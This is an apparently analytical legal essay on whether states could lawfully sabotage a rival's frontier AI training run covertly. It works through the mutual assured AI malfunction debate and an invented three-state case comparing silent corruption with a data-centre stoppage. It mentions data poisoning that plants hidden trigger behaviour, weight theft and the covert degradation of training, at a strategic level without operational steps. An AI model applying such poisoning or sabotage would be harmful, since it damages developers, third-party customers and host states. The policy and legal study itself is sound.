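# Necessity, countermeasures and retorsion as legal cover for covert AI sabotage

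## Covert sabotage of AI training and the law that governs it

In covert sabotage of AI training, a state secretly corrupts, delays or stops another state's AI project without publicly admitting it. No treaty deals with such sabotage by name, so it falls under general international law, which protects states from certain kinds of interference and sets out when a state may depart from its obligations. Short of war, a government that wants legal cover has three options. It can plead necessity, meaning that a breach was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It can present the operation as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful but non-forcible act by which an injured state tries to make a wrongdoer comply or repair the harm. Or it can limit itself to retorsion, which covers unfriendly acts that break no obligation and so need no legal excuse.

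### Why a state might want to stop a training run

A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which an AI model learns from data on a large cluster of chips. The model begins as a very large set of numbers. The chips pass data through it, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. Engineers monitor the model's performance and save copies at intervals, so if they discover a fault late, they usually lose only the work done since the last good copy. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that frontier training currently needs many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a project easy for other states to notice and open to interference, though they add that this could change.

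The best-known case for interfering with a rival's AI project comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and keeps control of it, the rival can dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, every state is in danger, including those that had no part in the project. Either prospect gives a state a reason to act before the project finishes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

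From this they derive a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The options escalate from espionage to covert degradation of training, then to overt cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centres and the infrastructure around them. Escalating in steps gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

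General international law has no rule that forbids spying as such, and a missile strike on a data centre is plainly a use of force. Covert degradation of training lies between the two, and the law on it is much less settled.

### What the critics object to

Deterrence normally needs a line that the other side can see. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that rivals can see each other's progress well enough. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours a halt to frontier development, found that deterrence by sabotage is circular, because a state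 would use the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that recursion is a usable line, that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that vague lines have deterred attacks before. They note that no one has taken down the US power grid by cyberattack, though nobody has published the exact threshold for a response. This may satisfy a strategist, but it is less useful to a lawyer, who has to show that a peril was imminent when the state acted.

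Sabotage might also achieve little. MIRI expects it only to delay a project, since developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In tabletop exercises that its essay describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a threatened state has little reason to give in, because it loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that interference can be worthwhile without stopping anything, because it signals resolve and forces the rival to spend money on protection.

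In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then carry out attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these put the chance that the regime emerges at about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and small changes in any of them change the result a lot, but they suggest that someone can take the logic seriously and still think the regime will probably not emerge.

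The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could lead to war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might start a conflict over ambiguous evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if better security makes covert methods unworkable, only the threat of missile attack remains. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming the strategy for dangers the race creates anyway. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM causes the tension, but a weaker one to the charge that an announced policy of sabotage makes it worse.

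Several critics propose alternatives. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would put most of the effort into resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, along with defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. These proposals also matter legally, because a plea of necessity fails if the state had another lawful way to protect itself, even a more expensive one.

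Whether threatening sabotage is aggression or self-defence is partly a legal dispute. Rehman and colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that norms will shift as governments grasp the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney say that states currently regard AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on data centres as completely unacceptable. An expected change in norms is not a legal defence for an operation carried out before that change happens.

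By then two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, had considered whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data on which Chinese AI systems train. *Attacking Big Data*, their Lieber Institute summary of a chapter they published in 2024, concludes that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack or a use of force, which rules out self-defence. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so the United States has no obvious wrong to answer with countermeasures. But Corn and Jensen think a carefully designed operation might break no rule at all, in which case the United States would need no legal excuse for it. Their summary tests sabotage against the rules on force and intervention. A state that treats sovereignty as a rule, so that intrusion into its networks can be a breach in itself, would not accept that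 those two tests are enough.

### Breach first, excuse second

International lawyers distinguish between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must and must not do. They include the ban on the use of force, the duty not to intervene coercively in another state's affairs, and the many obligations in treaties on trade and other subjects. Secondary rules apply once a state may have broken a primary rule. The commentary in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* describes them as the general conditions under which a state is responsible for wrongful conduct, and the legal consequences of that responsibility.

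The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the standard text of the secondary rules, the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the ILC Articles. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments largely treat them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required or permitted.

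Under the Articles, the first question is whether the conduct is attributable to the state. This condition is easily met for an intelligence agency or a military cyber unit, because a state is responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their orders. It is harder to meet for private hackers, whose acts count as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them, or later adopted their conduct as its own. The second question is whether the conduct breaches an obligation that binds the state at the time. If both conditions are met, the conduct is an internationally wrongful act unless some circumstance precludes its wrongfulness.

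The Articles list six such circumstances. A state cannot rely on consent if it keeps the operation secret from everyone affected. Force majeure covers irresistible events that leave a state no choice, and distress covers an official who has no other reasonable way to save lives in his or her care. Neither describes a planned operation against a foreign computer cluster. The other three are self-defence, countermeasures and necessity, and a state that relies on one of them must justify it. If the justification fails, the state must stop any continuing breach and make full reparation. Even if it succeeds, the state must comply with the original obligation again once the circumstance ends, and it may still owe compensation for material loss.

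Retorsion needs no excuse, so it is not on the list. The Commission's commentary defines it as unfriendly conduct that is consistent with all of the acting state's obligations, even where it responds to a wrong. Cutting back diplomatic contacts and withdrawing voluntary aid are typical examples. An embargo can be another, but only if no treaty requires the state to keep trading.

Countermeasures break an obligation, so the conditions on them are strict. Article 49 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows an injured state to take them only against the state responsible for a wrongful act, and only to induce that state to comply. The injured state may suspend its own obligations temporarily, and should as far as possible do so in a way that lets it resume them later. For example, if one state bars another's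 airlines in breach of an aviation treaty, the injured state may suspend the first state's landing rights under the same treaty until it complies, but not those of a neighbour that had no part in the dispute.

Unlike countermeasures, necessity can excuse a breach towards a state that has done nothing wrong, so the Commission limited it strictly. Under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation rules the plea out. Some governments wanted the limits spelled out further. According to a United Nations record, one delegation to the General Assembly's legal committee insisted in 2001 that the state invoking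 necessity must never be the sole judge of it, and that the article must not legitimise anticipatory self-defence.

Self-defence requires an armed attack, and governments disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may respond. The comparison below includes self-defence only to show where a different body of law begins to apply.

| Ground | Does it need a prior wrong? | May it break an obligation? | May it use force? | May it affect third states? |
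|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | No | No | No | Yes, if it breaks no obligation owed to them |
| Countermeasures | Yes, a breach by the target state | Yes, for a time, towards that state only | No | Only incidentally; breaches of their rights remain wrongful |
| Necessity | No, but it needs a grave and imminent peril | Yes, if there is no other way | No, on the prevailing view | Yes, short of seriously impairing their essential interests |
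| Self-defence | Yes, an armed attack | Yes | Yes, if necessary and proportionate | The ILC Articles leave this open |

The third-state column matters to a state that fears a rival's training run because large data centres often serve customers from many countries and may stand on the territory of a state with no stake in the rivalry. A countermeasure does not excuse a breach of those states' rights, whatever the rival has done. Necessity might excuse such a breach, but its conditions are the hardest to meet.

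### An invented case

The states, the laboratory and the figures in this case are all invented.

A private laboratory from State B is training a frontier model in a data centre in State C. The centre has 100,000 chips. The laboratory rents 60,000 of them for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour, or $2.88 million a day and $259.2 million for the whole run. Customers from a dozen countries rent the other 40,000 at the same price, for a total of $1.92 million a day. State A runs a comparable AI project. Its experts' estimates of the chance that the laboratory's run leads to catastrophe range from 1% to 20%.

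Most of these facts make A's legal position harder to defend. The laboratory is private, so its conduct does not automatically count as B's. The building stands in C, the host state, and neither C nor the other customers have wronged A. A's own project weakens any claim that it acted for the sake of humanity.

The experts' range is realistically wide. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to harm other people. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given quite different figures on different occasions. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote him suggesting 10% over 20 years as a reasonable number for governments, and also saying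 that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. These estimates all concern AI development as a whole. The risk from one 90-day run should be lower, perhaps much lower, and there is no agreed way to calculate it. The real figures therefore support the width of the invented range better than its upper end.

State A is weighing three options:

1. Silent corruption of the training run, which the laboratory discovers only after it has wasted 30 days of computation. At $2.88 million a day the loss is $86.4 million, all of it the laboratory's.
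2. A 10-day stoppage of the whole data centre. The laboratory loses $28.8 million and the other customers lose $19.2 million.
3. A cut-off of chip supplies, with no intrusion into anyone's network.

Silent corruption costs the laboratory three times as much as the stoppage does, but it spares the other customers if it does not spread. The stoppage causes a $48 million loss, and 40% of it falls on those customers, who have nothing to do with the dispute. Neither operation ends the project. If the laboratory repeats the lost work at the same pace, it finishes on day 120 after the corruption and on day 100 after the stoppage. The loss figures cover only rented computing time and exclude salaries, missed contracts and the harm a month's delay does to a laboratory racing its competitors.

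There is no comparable figure for the chip cut-off. The laboratory can already use 60,000 working chips, so the cut-off would barely affect the current run, except by making replacements harder to find. It would mainly affect the next run, and how much would depend on how long A keeps it up and whether other suppliers step in.

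## Which rules of international law the sabotage would break

A lawyer advising State A would first check whether the operation breaks any rule of international law. If it breaks none, A needs no excuse and does not have to show that the laboratory's run is dangerous or that State B has done anything wrong. The rules most likely to apply are respect for another state's sovereignty, non-intervention, and the ban on the use of force.

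### The argument that precise sabotage breaks no rule

Corn and Jensen write in their Lieber Institute summary that international law has no rule against sabotage as such, or against espionage, so a lawyer has to test each operation against rules that states made for other purposes. They think that data poisoning, or corrupting the material a model learns from, is unlikely to amount to force. That leaves the rule against intervention, which requires coercion. In their view, whether an operation is coercive depends on the result the attacker intends, not on who owns the data or the act of corrupting it.

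Corn and Jensen concede that poisoning might be coercive if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or to deprive China of a prerogative that the law protects. The answer could also depend on where the data came from and how valuable they are at that stage of development. This concession could weaken State A's case, because a state that corrupts a frontier training run does so for some further purpose. The purpose that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe is to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence, which is close to the intention Corn and Jensen treat as coercive. Corn and Jensen's argument that poisoning is not coercive therefore works best for sabotage too minor to have much strategic value.

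States have long practised sabotage outside war. German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, and in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that led to a pipeline disaster. Both cases ended in physical destruction, so they are poor evidence that quietly corrupting data is lawful.

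The larger gap in the Lieber Institute summary is sovereignty. The chapter it summarises does review sovereignty, along with countermeasures and necessity, and reaches the same conclusion. Corn's earlier work helps explain why. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Sovereignty*, part of a public database of government positions, cites a 2017 article in which Corn and Robert Taylor describe sovereignty as a principle that guides how states behave towards each other. On that view, a lawyer only needs to test for force and intervention. Most governments that have published a position disagree with it.

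### Whether entering the network is already a breach

Sovereignty gives a state exclusive authority over its territory, including the computers there, whether the government or a private company owns them. So if A breaches any state's territorial sovereignty by breaking into the data centre, the first victim is the host state, C, even though A's target is a laboratory from B.

Governments disagree about how much an intruder has to do before it breaches international law, and the strictest treat entry itself as enough. The African Union, which has 55 members, declared in its *Common African Position on the Application of International Law* (2024) that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, however little harm it does. It argued that states differ so widely in technical ability that requiring a minimum level of harm would in practice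 privilege the most powerful. It took this point from the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's justification for sweeping mines in Albanian waters without permission.

France came close to this position in 2019 but hedged, saying that penetrating French systems without authorisation or producing effects on French territory by digital means "may" be a breach. China's 2021 position also lists unauthorised penetration among the acts that can violate sovereignty.

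Commentators often put Austria in the same group, but its 2024 paper is less clear. Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Austria (2024)* says that cyber espionage, including against companies, "may" violate sovereignty. Austria's example of a definite violation is an intrusion that forces a foreign ministry to shut down and clean its whole system. But Austria also says that the law of state responsibility cannot justify planting "logic bombs" in foreign networks before the other state has committed any wrong. Just Security drew the natural inference that Austria must regard the planting as a breach, since a lawful act would need no justification. It also asked why, if breaking into a chip maker's network to steal secrets is a breach, any other unauthorised access should be different, and Austria has not explained. The statement on logic bombs still matters to State A, because covert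 sabotage usually begins with access obtained well in advance.

A larger group of mostly Western states accepts sovereignty as a rule but looks for harmful effects before finding a breach. Their model is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, written by experts under the auspices of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. Under the manual, an operation can breach sovereignty by causing physical damage or loss of functionality, or by interfering with inherently governmental functions such as elections and tax collection. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed this approach, though they differ on details that matter a great deal here.

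The ten-day stoppage is the easier of the two operations to classify, because a data centre that cannot operate for ten days has plainly lost its function. The loss affects all its customers. If some of them are hospitals or tax offices, A may also have interfered with governmental functions, which in Canada's view include health care and the services it depends on. Canada also counts unintended effects, so A could not avoid responsibility by saying it meant to stop only one laboratory.

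Silent corruption fits the test less well, because the chips keep running and the laboratory loses only computing time. Canada says that a loss of function can be a breach if its harmful effects resemble those of physical damage, but that forcing someone to reboot a machine or reinstall its operating system probably is not. Going back to a saved copy seems similar to reinstalling, although Canada also considers economic disruption, and $86.4 million is a large amount. Germany accepts that some substantial software failures may count. Sweden says that altering data without causing physical harm may violate sovereignty even when the system is private, and Ireland lists interference with data alongside physical damage.

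*Beyond State-Centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016) had already taken the broader view. It reported that the experts behind the first edition of the Tallinn Manual, a project Schmitt led, could agree only that an operation that causes damage is a breach. Schmitt and Watts would also find a breach whenever a state enters a system without authority and alters or destroys data, especially if this appreciably disrupts commerce. The silent corruption is unlawful on that test. They were less sure about a temporary denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic until it stops responding. So on their reasoning, a stoppage that A caused this way might be harder to condemn than the corruption, although more people would notice it.

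Britain rejects the whole approach. In 2018 its attorney general said he was not persuaded that the general principle of sovereignty creates a specific ban on cyber activity below the level of intervention, and the government repeated that position in 2021 and 2022. The United States has been more guarded. It says remote operations on computers in another country are not automatically unlawful, especially when they have little or no effect. In 2021 it added that an operation below the thresholds of force and intervention could still violate international law in some circumstances, but it did not specify the circumstances or the rule. If State A held the American position, it could not be sure that its own lawyers would clear either operation.

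Governments have continued to publish positions since then. ComplexDiscovery reported a survey that found 17 NATO members had issued their own by early 2026, while ten more relied on a declaration the European Union adopted in November 2024. Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) covered new papers from Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea, and reported that Thailand says sovereignty applies fully to what states do in cyberspace. That makes it harder to argue that sovereignty has no legal force online, but it does not settle how much harm an operation must cause to breach it.

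### What the permissive view costs

Masahiro Kurosaki, a professor of international law who advises Japan's defence ministry, argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that states cannot easily have both freedom to operate in foreign networks and protection for their own AI systems. He starts with two threats to AI developers. The first is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Copying them leaves the original working normally, so the victim has no damage to point to. The second is poisoning of training data, which can plant hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, perhaps years later. Until then, the victim may be unable to prove that anything has stopped working.

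According to Kurosaki, an effects test protects the victim state late or never, and the British position does not protect it at all, because secretly altering training data does not take away a government's freedom to choose its policy. A state that cannot classify the intrusion as a breach cannot justify countermeasures, which require a prior wrongful act. It can still use retorsion or plead necessity, but necessity requires a grave and imminent peril, which is hard to show when the damage is hidden.

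Meanwhile, the same governments have been describing AI as close to a national security asset. Kurosaki cites the American export control on advanced model weights, which Washington rescinded in May 2025, and the Pax Silica declaration. The declaration's 24 signatories, including Britain and Japan, promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". He expects such statements to push customary law towards the strict view. He argues that Washington's legal position conflicts with its policies and that it can no longer put off the choice, though he does not say it must adopt the strict view.

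The paradox is real, but Kurosaki probably overstates how well the strict view would solve it. To show that poisoning is practical, he cites research finding that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60. Those datasets come largely from the open web, and an attacker can tamper with public web pages without entering the victim's network. A rule against unauthorised access would not cover that kind of poisoning. France's wording, which also includes effects on its territory, might cover it.

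He also treats the states that look for effects as more alike than they are. Sweden and Ireland have said that interference with data can be enough for a breach. The silent corruption of the laboratory's run is also easier to prove than a hidden trigger, because the laboratory discovers it and can count the days it lost.

Kurosaki's forecast about customary law is the least certain part of his argument. Customary law needs both general practice and acceptance of that practice as law (opinio juris), and the states with the most capable cyber forces have mostly not joined the strict group. China has endorsed strict language, yet many governments accuse it of large-scale intrusion. Kurosaki correctly replies that breaking a rule while denying the act does not weaken the rule, as the International Court of Justice explained in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. But this reasoning applies to rules that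 already exist, and it does less to show that a new one has formed.

State A faces the same choice because it has its own AI project to protect. If its lawyers argue that secret interference with a training run does not breach sovereignty, B can later use the same argument to defend interfering with A's project.

### Whether a target can be coerced without knowing it

Even a state that does not treat sovereignty as a binding rule accepts the ban on intervention. The standard statement of the ban is in paragraph 205 of the Nicaragua judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for supporting armed rebels against Nicaragua's government. A prohibited intervention must bear on a matter that the target state is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and it must use coercion.

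Whether to allow, fund or forbid frontier AI is normally a matter reserved to the state. But the laboratory is private, and Schmitt and Watts say that operations against companies usually fall outside the rule against intervention, because the attacker neither means to coerce the state nor touches such a matter. That changes if the attacker targets a company to force a decision on its government. Sabotage by State A could therefore be an intervention if A means to make State B give up its AI policy, but probably not if A means to help its own developers win customers.

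The court did not define coercion, and the term has two meanings. In the more familiar one, the attacker pressures the target's decision by threatening consequences unless it complies, so the target has to know about the demand. In the other, the attacker makes no demand and takes the matter out of the target's control, as when a state secretly changes the vote count in a foreign election. Many governments nonetheless treat election tampering as a leading example of prohibited intervention.

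Suppose the laboratory's engineers find the corruption, blame a software bug and restore an earlier copy of the model, and B's government never suspects an attack. If coercion means extortion, A has not coerced B, because B has received no demand and felt no pressure. The result is the same under Austria's definition, which requires that one state seek to compel another to change its behaviour. The African Union defines coercion more loosely, as a policy designed to restrain a foreign state's will, but this is still hard to apply to a government that has noticed nothing.

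If taking away control is enough for coercion, A cannot defend itself by saying that B never noticed the sabotage. Rigging a vote count works best when nobody notices, and it would be odd for the law to excuse it for that reason. Britain has moved in this direction. Its attorney general said in 2022 that disruptive cyber operations might be coercive even if nobody can identify a specific act the target was forced into. This makes Kurosaki's reading of the British position less secure than he suggests, since silent corruption could fall under a rule that Britain does accept.

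There are still good arguments for A. Australia and New Zealand describe coercion as a loss of control over matters of an inherently sovereign nature, and training a commercial model is hardly such a matter. If B had commissioned the model for its armed forces, the argument would be much weaker. The amount of control B loses also matters. The laboratory still finishes the model after the silent corruption, so A has delayed B's choice without removing it. Germany compares the scale and effect of a cyber measure with those of coercion by other means, and a month's delay might not reach that level. A campaign that spoiled every attempt would come much closer to it.

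B would also have difficulty proving intent. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Prohibition of intervention* says that coercion requires intent and a causal link to the target's affairs, and that causing a nuisance without a particular goal is not enough. A state that hides its part in the operation will not supply proof of its purpose, but B's lawyers could infer that purpose from the timing and choice of target.

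Mutual assured AI malfunction would make B's case easier because it relies on an open threat. If A warns B that it will sabotage any bid for superintelligence, it has made a demand backed by a threat, and B no longer has to recognise each failure as an attack. The African Union says that threats can be coercive and that an unsuccessful attempt is still unlawful. On that view, A might violate the rule with the warning alone. Wrecking one run without saying anything would be easier to defend as non-coercive, but it would deter no one. Governments also disagree about how far trade measures can count as coercion.

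All this assumes that B was free to let the run go ahead. If B had a duty to other states to prevent it, B would not be free to decide the matter, and pressure to make B comply would fall outside the ban on intervention. But State A would bear the risk of being wrong about the duty, and breaking into a building in C could still violate C's sovereignty.

### Where sabotage becomes force

The use-of-force threshold matters to A mainly because A could not invoke the available excuses for an operation that crossed it. Governments generally compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a conventional act of violence. The African Union would treat an operation as a use of force if it destroys or permanently disables critical infrastructure or civilian objects. Austria gives the example of an attack that severely damages a power station and blacks out a large area for several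 hours. Corn and Jensen write that many people consider Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, a use of force, although no state has said so.

Neither of A's operations seems to reach this level. The corruption wastes computing time but damages no equipment, and the stoppage ends after ten days with the data centre intact. The stoppage is riskier because Austria says an operation causing only non-physical damage may also be a use of force, and because an outage could injure people if a hospital depended on the data centre. If the shutdown went wrong and ruined the cooling system and several thousand chips, A's legal position would be much worse.

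If the sabotage amounted to a use of force, A could not justify it as a countermeasure, even if B had clearly committed an earlier breach. Under Article 50 of the ILC Articles, countermeasures must not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force, and Austria applies the same limit to cyber operations. The article refers to force in general, so B would not have to show that the damage was especially grave.

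Necessity is more disputed because the relevant provision, Article 26 ("Compliance with peremptory norms"), does not mention force by name. It provides that no circumstance can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. Whether the article bars every forcible act therefore depends on how much of the ban on force is peremptory.

The prevailing view is that the entire ban on the use of force is peremptory, so necessity can never excuse force. Austria and the African Union both call the ban peremptory without distinguishing grave cases from minor ones, although Morocco entered a reservation to the African Union's use of the term. Some scholars, relying on the International Law Commission's work from 1980, think that only the ban on aggression, the most serious kind of force, is peremptory. On their reading, necessity could still excuse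 a small forcible operation. At least one scholar goes further, arguing that the general ban ceased to be peremptory after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The narrower reading would give A a defence it otherwise lacks, but that is a weak reason to accept it. A cannot claim self-defence, because training a model is not an armed attack, so without necessity it would have no defence for destroying even a few racks of chips. However, the African Union says the ban on force has only two exceptions, self-defence and authorisation by the UN Security Council, and a plea of necessity for limited force would add a third. Article 25 also rules the plea out when the obligation itself excludes it, and a ban with a closed list of exceptions arguably does. A court could therefore reject the plea without deciding whether every use of force breaches a peremptory norm.

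Vidmar (2015), in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, argues that the ILC Articles confuse two kinds of defence. A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse, in the usual legal sense, leaves the act wrongful but spares the actor some or all of the consequences. If states adopted this distinction, a court might be able to condemn a limited use of force and still consider the danger when deciding what A owed. The Articles do not draw the distinction this way, so A could not safely rely on it when planning an operation.

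### How the two operations compare

The comparison below assumes that A enters the data centre's network without permission, damages no hardware and makes no demand. The last column names the state that would have the most direct claim.

| Rule or view | Silent corruption, 30 days of work lost | Ten-day stoppage of the data centre | Main claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty: unauthorised access is enough | Breach | Breach | C |
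| Sovereignty: harmful effects required | Disputed; stronger if altering data counts | Probably a breach | C |
| Sovereignty: British view | No breach | No breach | None |
| Sovereignty: American view | Unclear | Unclear, but the larger effects count against A | C |
| Intervention: coercion as extortion | No breach | No breach | B |
| Intervention: coercion as loss of control | Arguable if A means to deny B the model | Arguable, but the delay is shorter | B |
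| Use of force | Very unlikely | Unlikely | C |

A is less likely to breach sovereignty with the silent corruption than with the stoppage, although the corruption harms the laboratory more. The effects test mainly covers effects on equipment and services, so a large loss that leaves both in working order can fall outside it.

State A cannot choose the row it likes best, because a court would ask what customary law requires, and C's lawyers would quote anything A had said when foreign agencies broke into A's networks. If C has sided with Britain, it would be awkward for C to complain that A violated its sovereignty. If C belongs to the African Union, it has already said that such a break-in is unlawful, whatever happened to the training run. But the African Union has reserved its position on countermeasures and the limits of necessity, so its members have not yet said collectively when they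 would accept either as an excuse.

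## Whether building dangerous AI breaches an obligation

If either of State A's operations breaks a rule, A needs an excuse, and its lawyers will probably look at countermeasures first. A can take countermeasures only if State B has already broken an obligation owed to A. Even a well-founded fear of what the laboratory's model might do is not enough. A's lawyers have to name the rule that was broken and, because the laboratory is a private company, show that B itself broke it. The training run is the obvious candidate for the breach, because A wants to stop it. If that argument fails, A could turn to other grievances, such as hacking and theft.

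### What governments have agreed about frontier AI

No treaty in force forbids a state to train a powerful model or to let a company do so. The closest attempt is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) calls the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. The convention requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but leaves that judgment to the party. It does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it would normally not cover a training run.

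In November 2026 governments and the UN made several statements that A's lawyers might want to cite, the most detailed of which is the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. The United States and China are not on the list. The developers promised to build in mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so each government largely decides what it has promised. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth.

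Companies cannot conclude treaties, so their signatures beside those of heads of government suggest that nobody thought the document was a treaty. The policy makers also recognised a need for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This actually counts against A, because they would have had less reason to write it if they thought dangerous training was already unlawful.

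On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's report from a summit in Barbados, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation means agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A Secretary-General cannot create obligations for states by asking for them, and his request implies that the baselines do not exist yet. At the summit, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which is closer to claiming a right to build AI than to accepting a duty not to.

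The Manchester Compact is at an even earlier stage. On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. There is no agreed text, so B cannot have breached the compact.

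Declarations like these can still have some legal effect. A public promise binds a state that intends to be bound, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about French statements that atmospheric nuclear testing would end. General commitments to cooperate are unlikely to show that intention. They are more likely to be useful as evidence of what reasonable care involves. If B had signed the Paris Call and then let the laboratory train without any means of shutting the run down, A could argue that B had fallen below a standard it endorsed. But this argument helps A only if B already owed it a duty of care.

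### From smelter fumes to the climate

That duty, if it exists, comes from custom. The usual starting point is the arbitration over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes drifted across the border and damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, where clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. The tribunal allowed the smelter to keep operating, but imposed emission limits and monitoring.

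In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. It said that every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The judgment should also make A cautious, because the court held that Albania's wrong did not excuse Britain's minesweeping.

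In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river the countries share. The court treated prevention as a duty of due diligence, requiring a state to adopt suitable rules and be reasonably vigilant in enforcing them. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. Uruguay had breached treaty duties to inform Argentina before authorising the mills. But Argentina had not proved harmful pollution, and the court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the operating mill.

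On 23 July 2025 the court applied this line of cases to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion. The opinion does not bind states by itself, but it carries great authority on what custom requires. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, explains that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent significant harm to the climate system, a standard of care the court called "stringent". The more likely and serious the possible harm, the more a state has to do. It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to assess the risk, and new knowledge can raise the standard. Precaution, international standards and the state's own capabilities also affect what counts as enough. The state may also have to assess particular projects and consult other states about them.

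The court described a separate duty to cooperate. States must make good-faith efforts towards collective action, although they need not conclude a treaty.

### Whether the duty covers AI

A could argue that if the standard of care rises with the size of the possible harm, a risk of human extinction should demand a great deal of care. But the court was interpreting a duty to protect the environment, and three of the four decisions above concern pollution or emissions.

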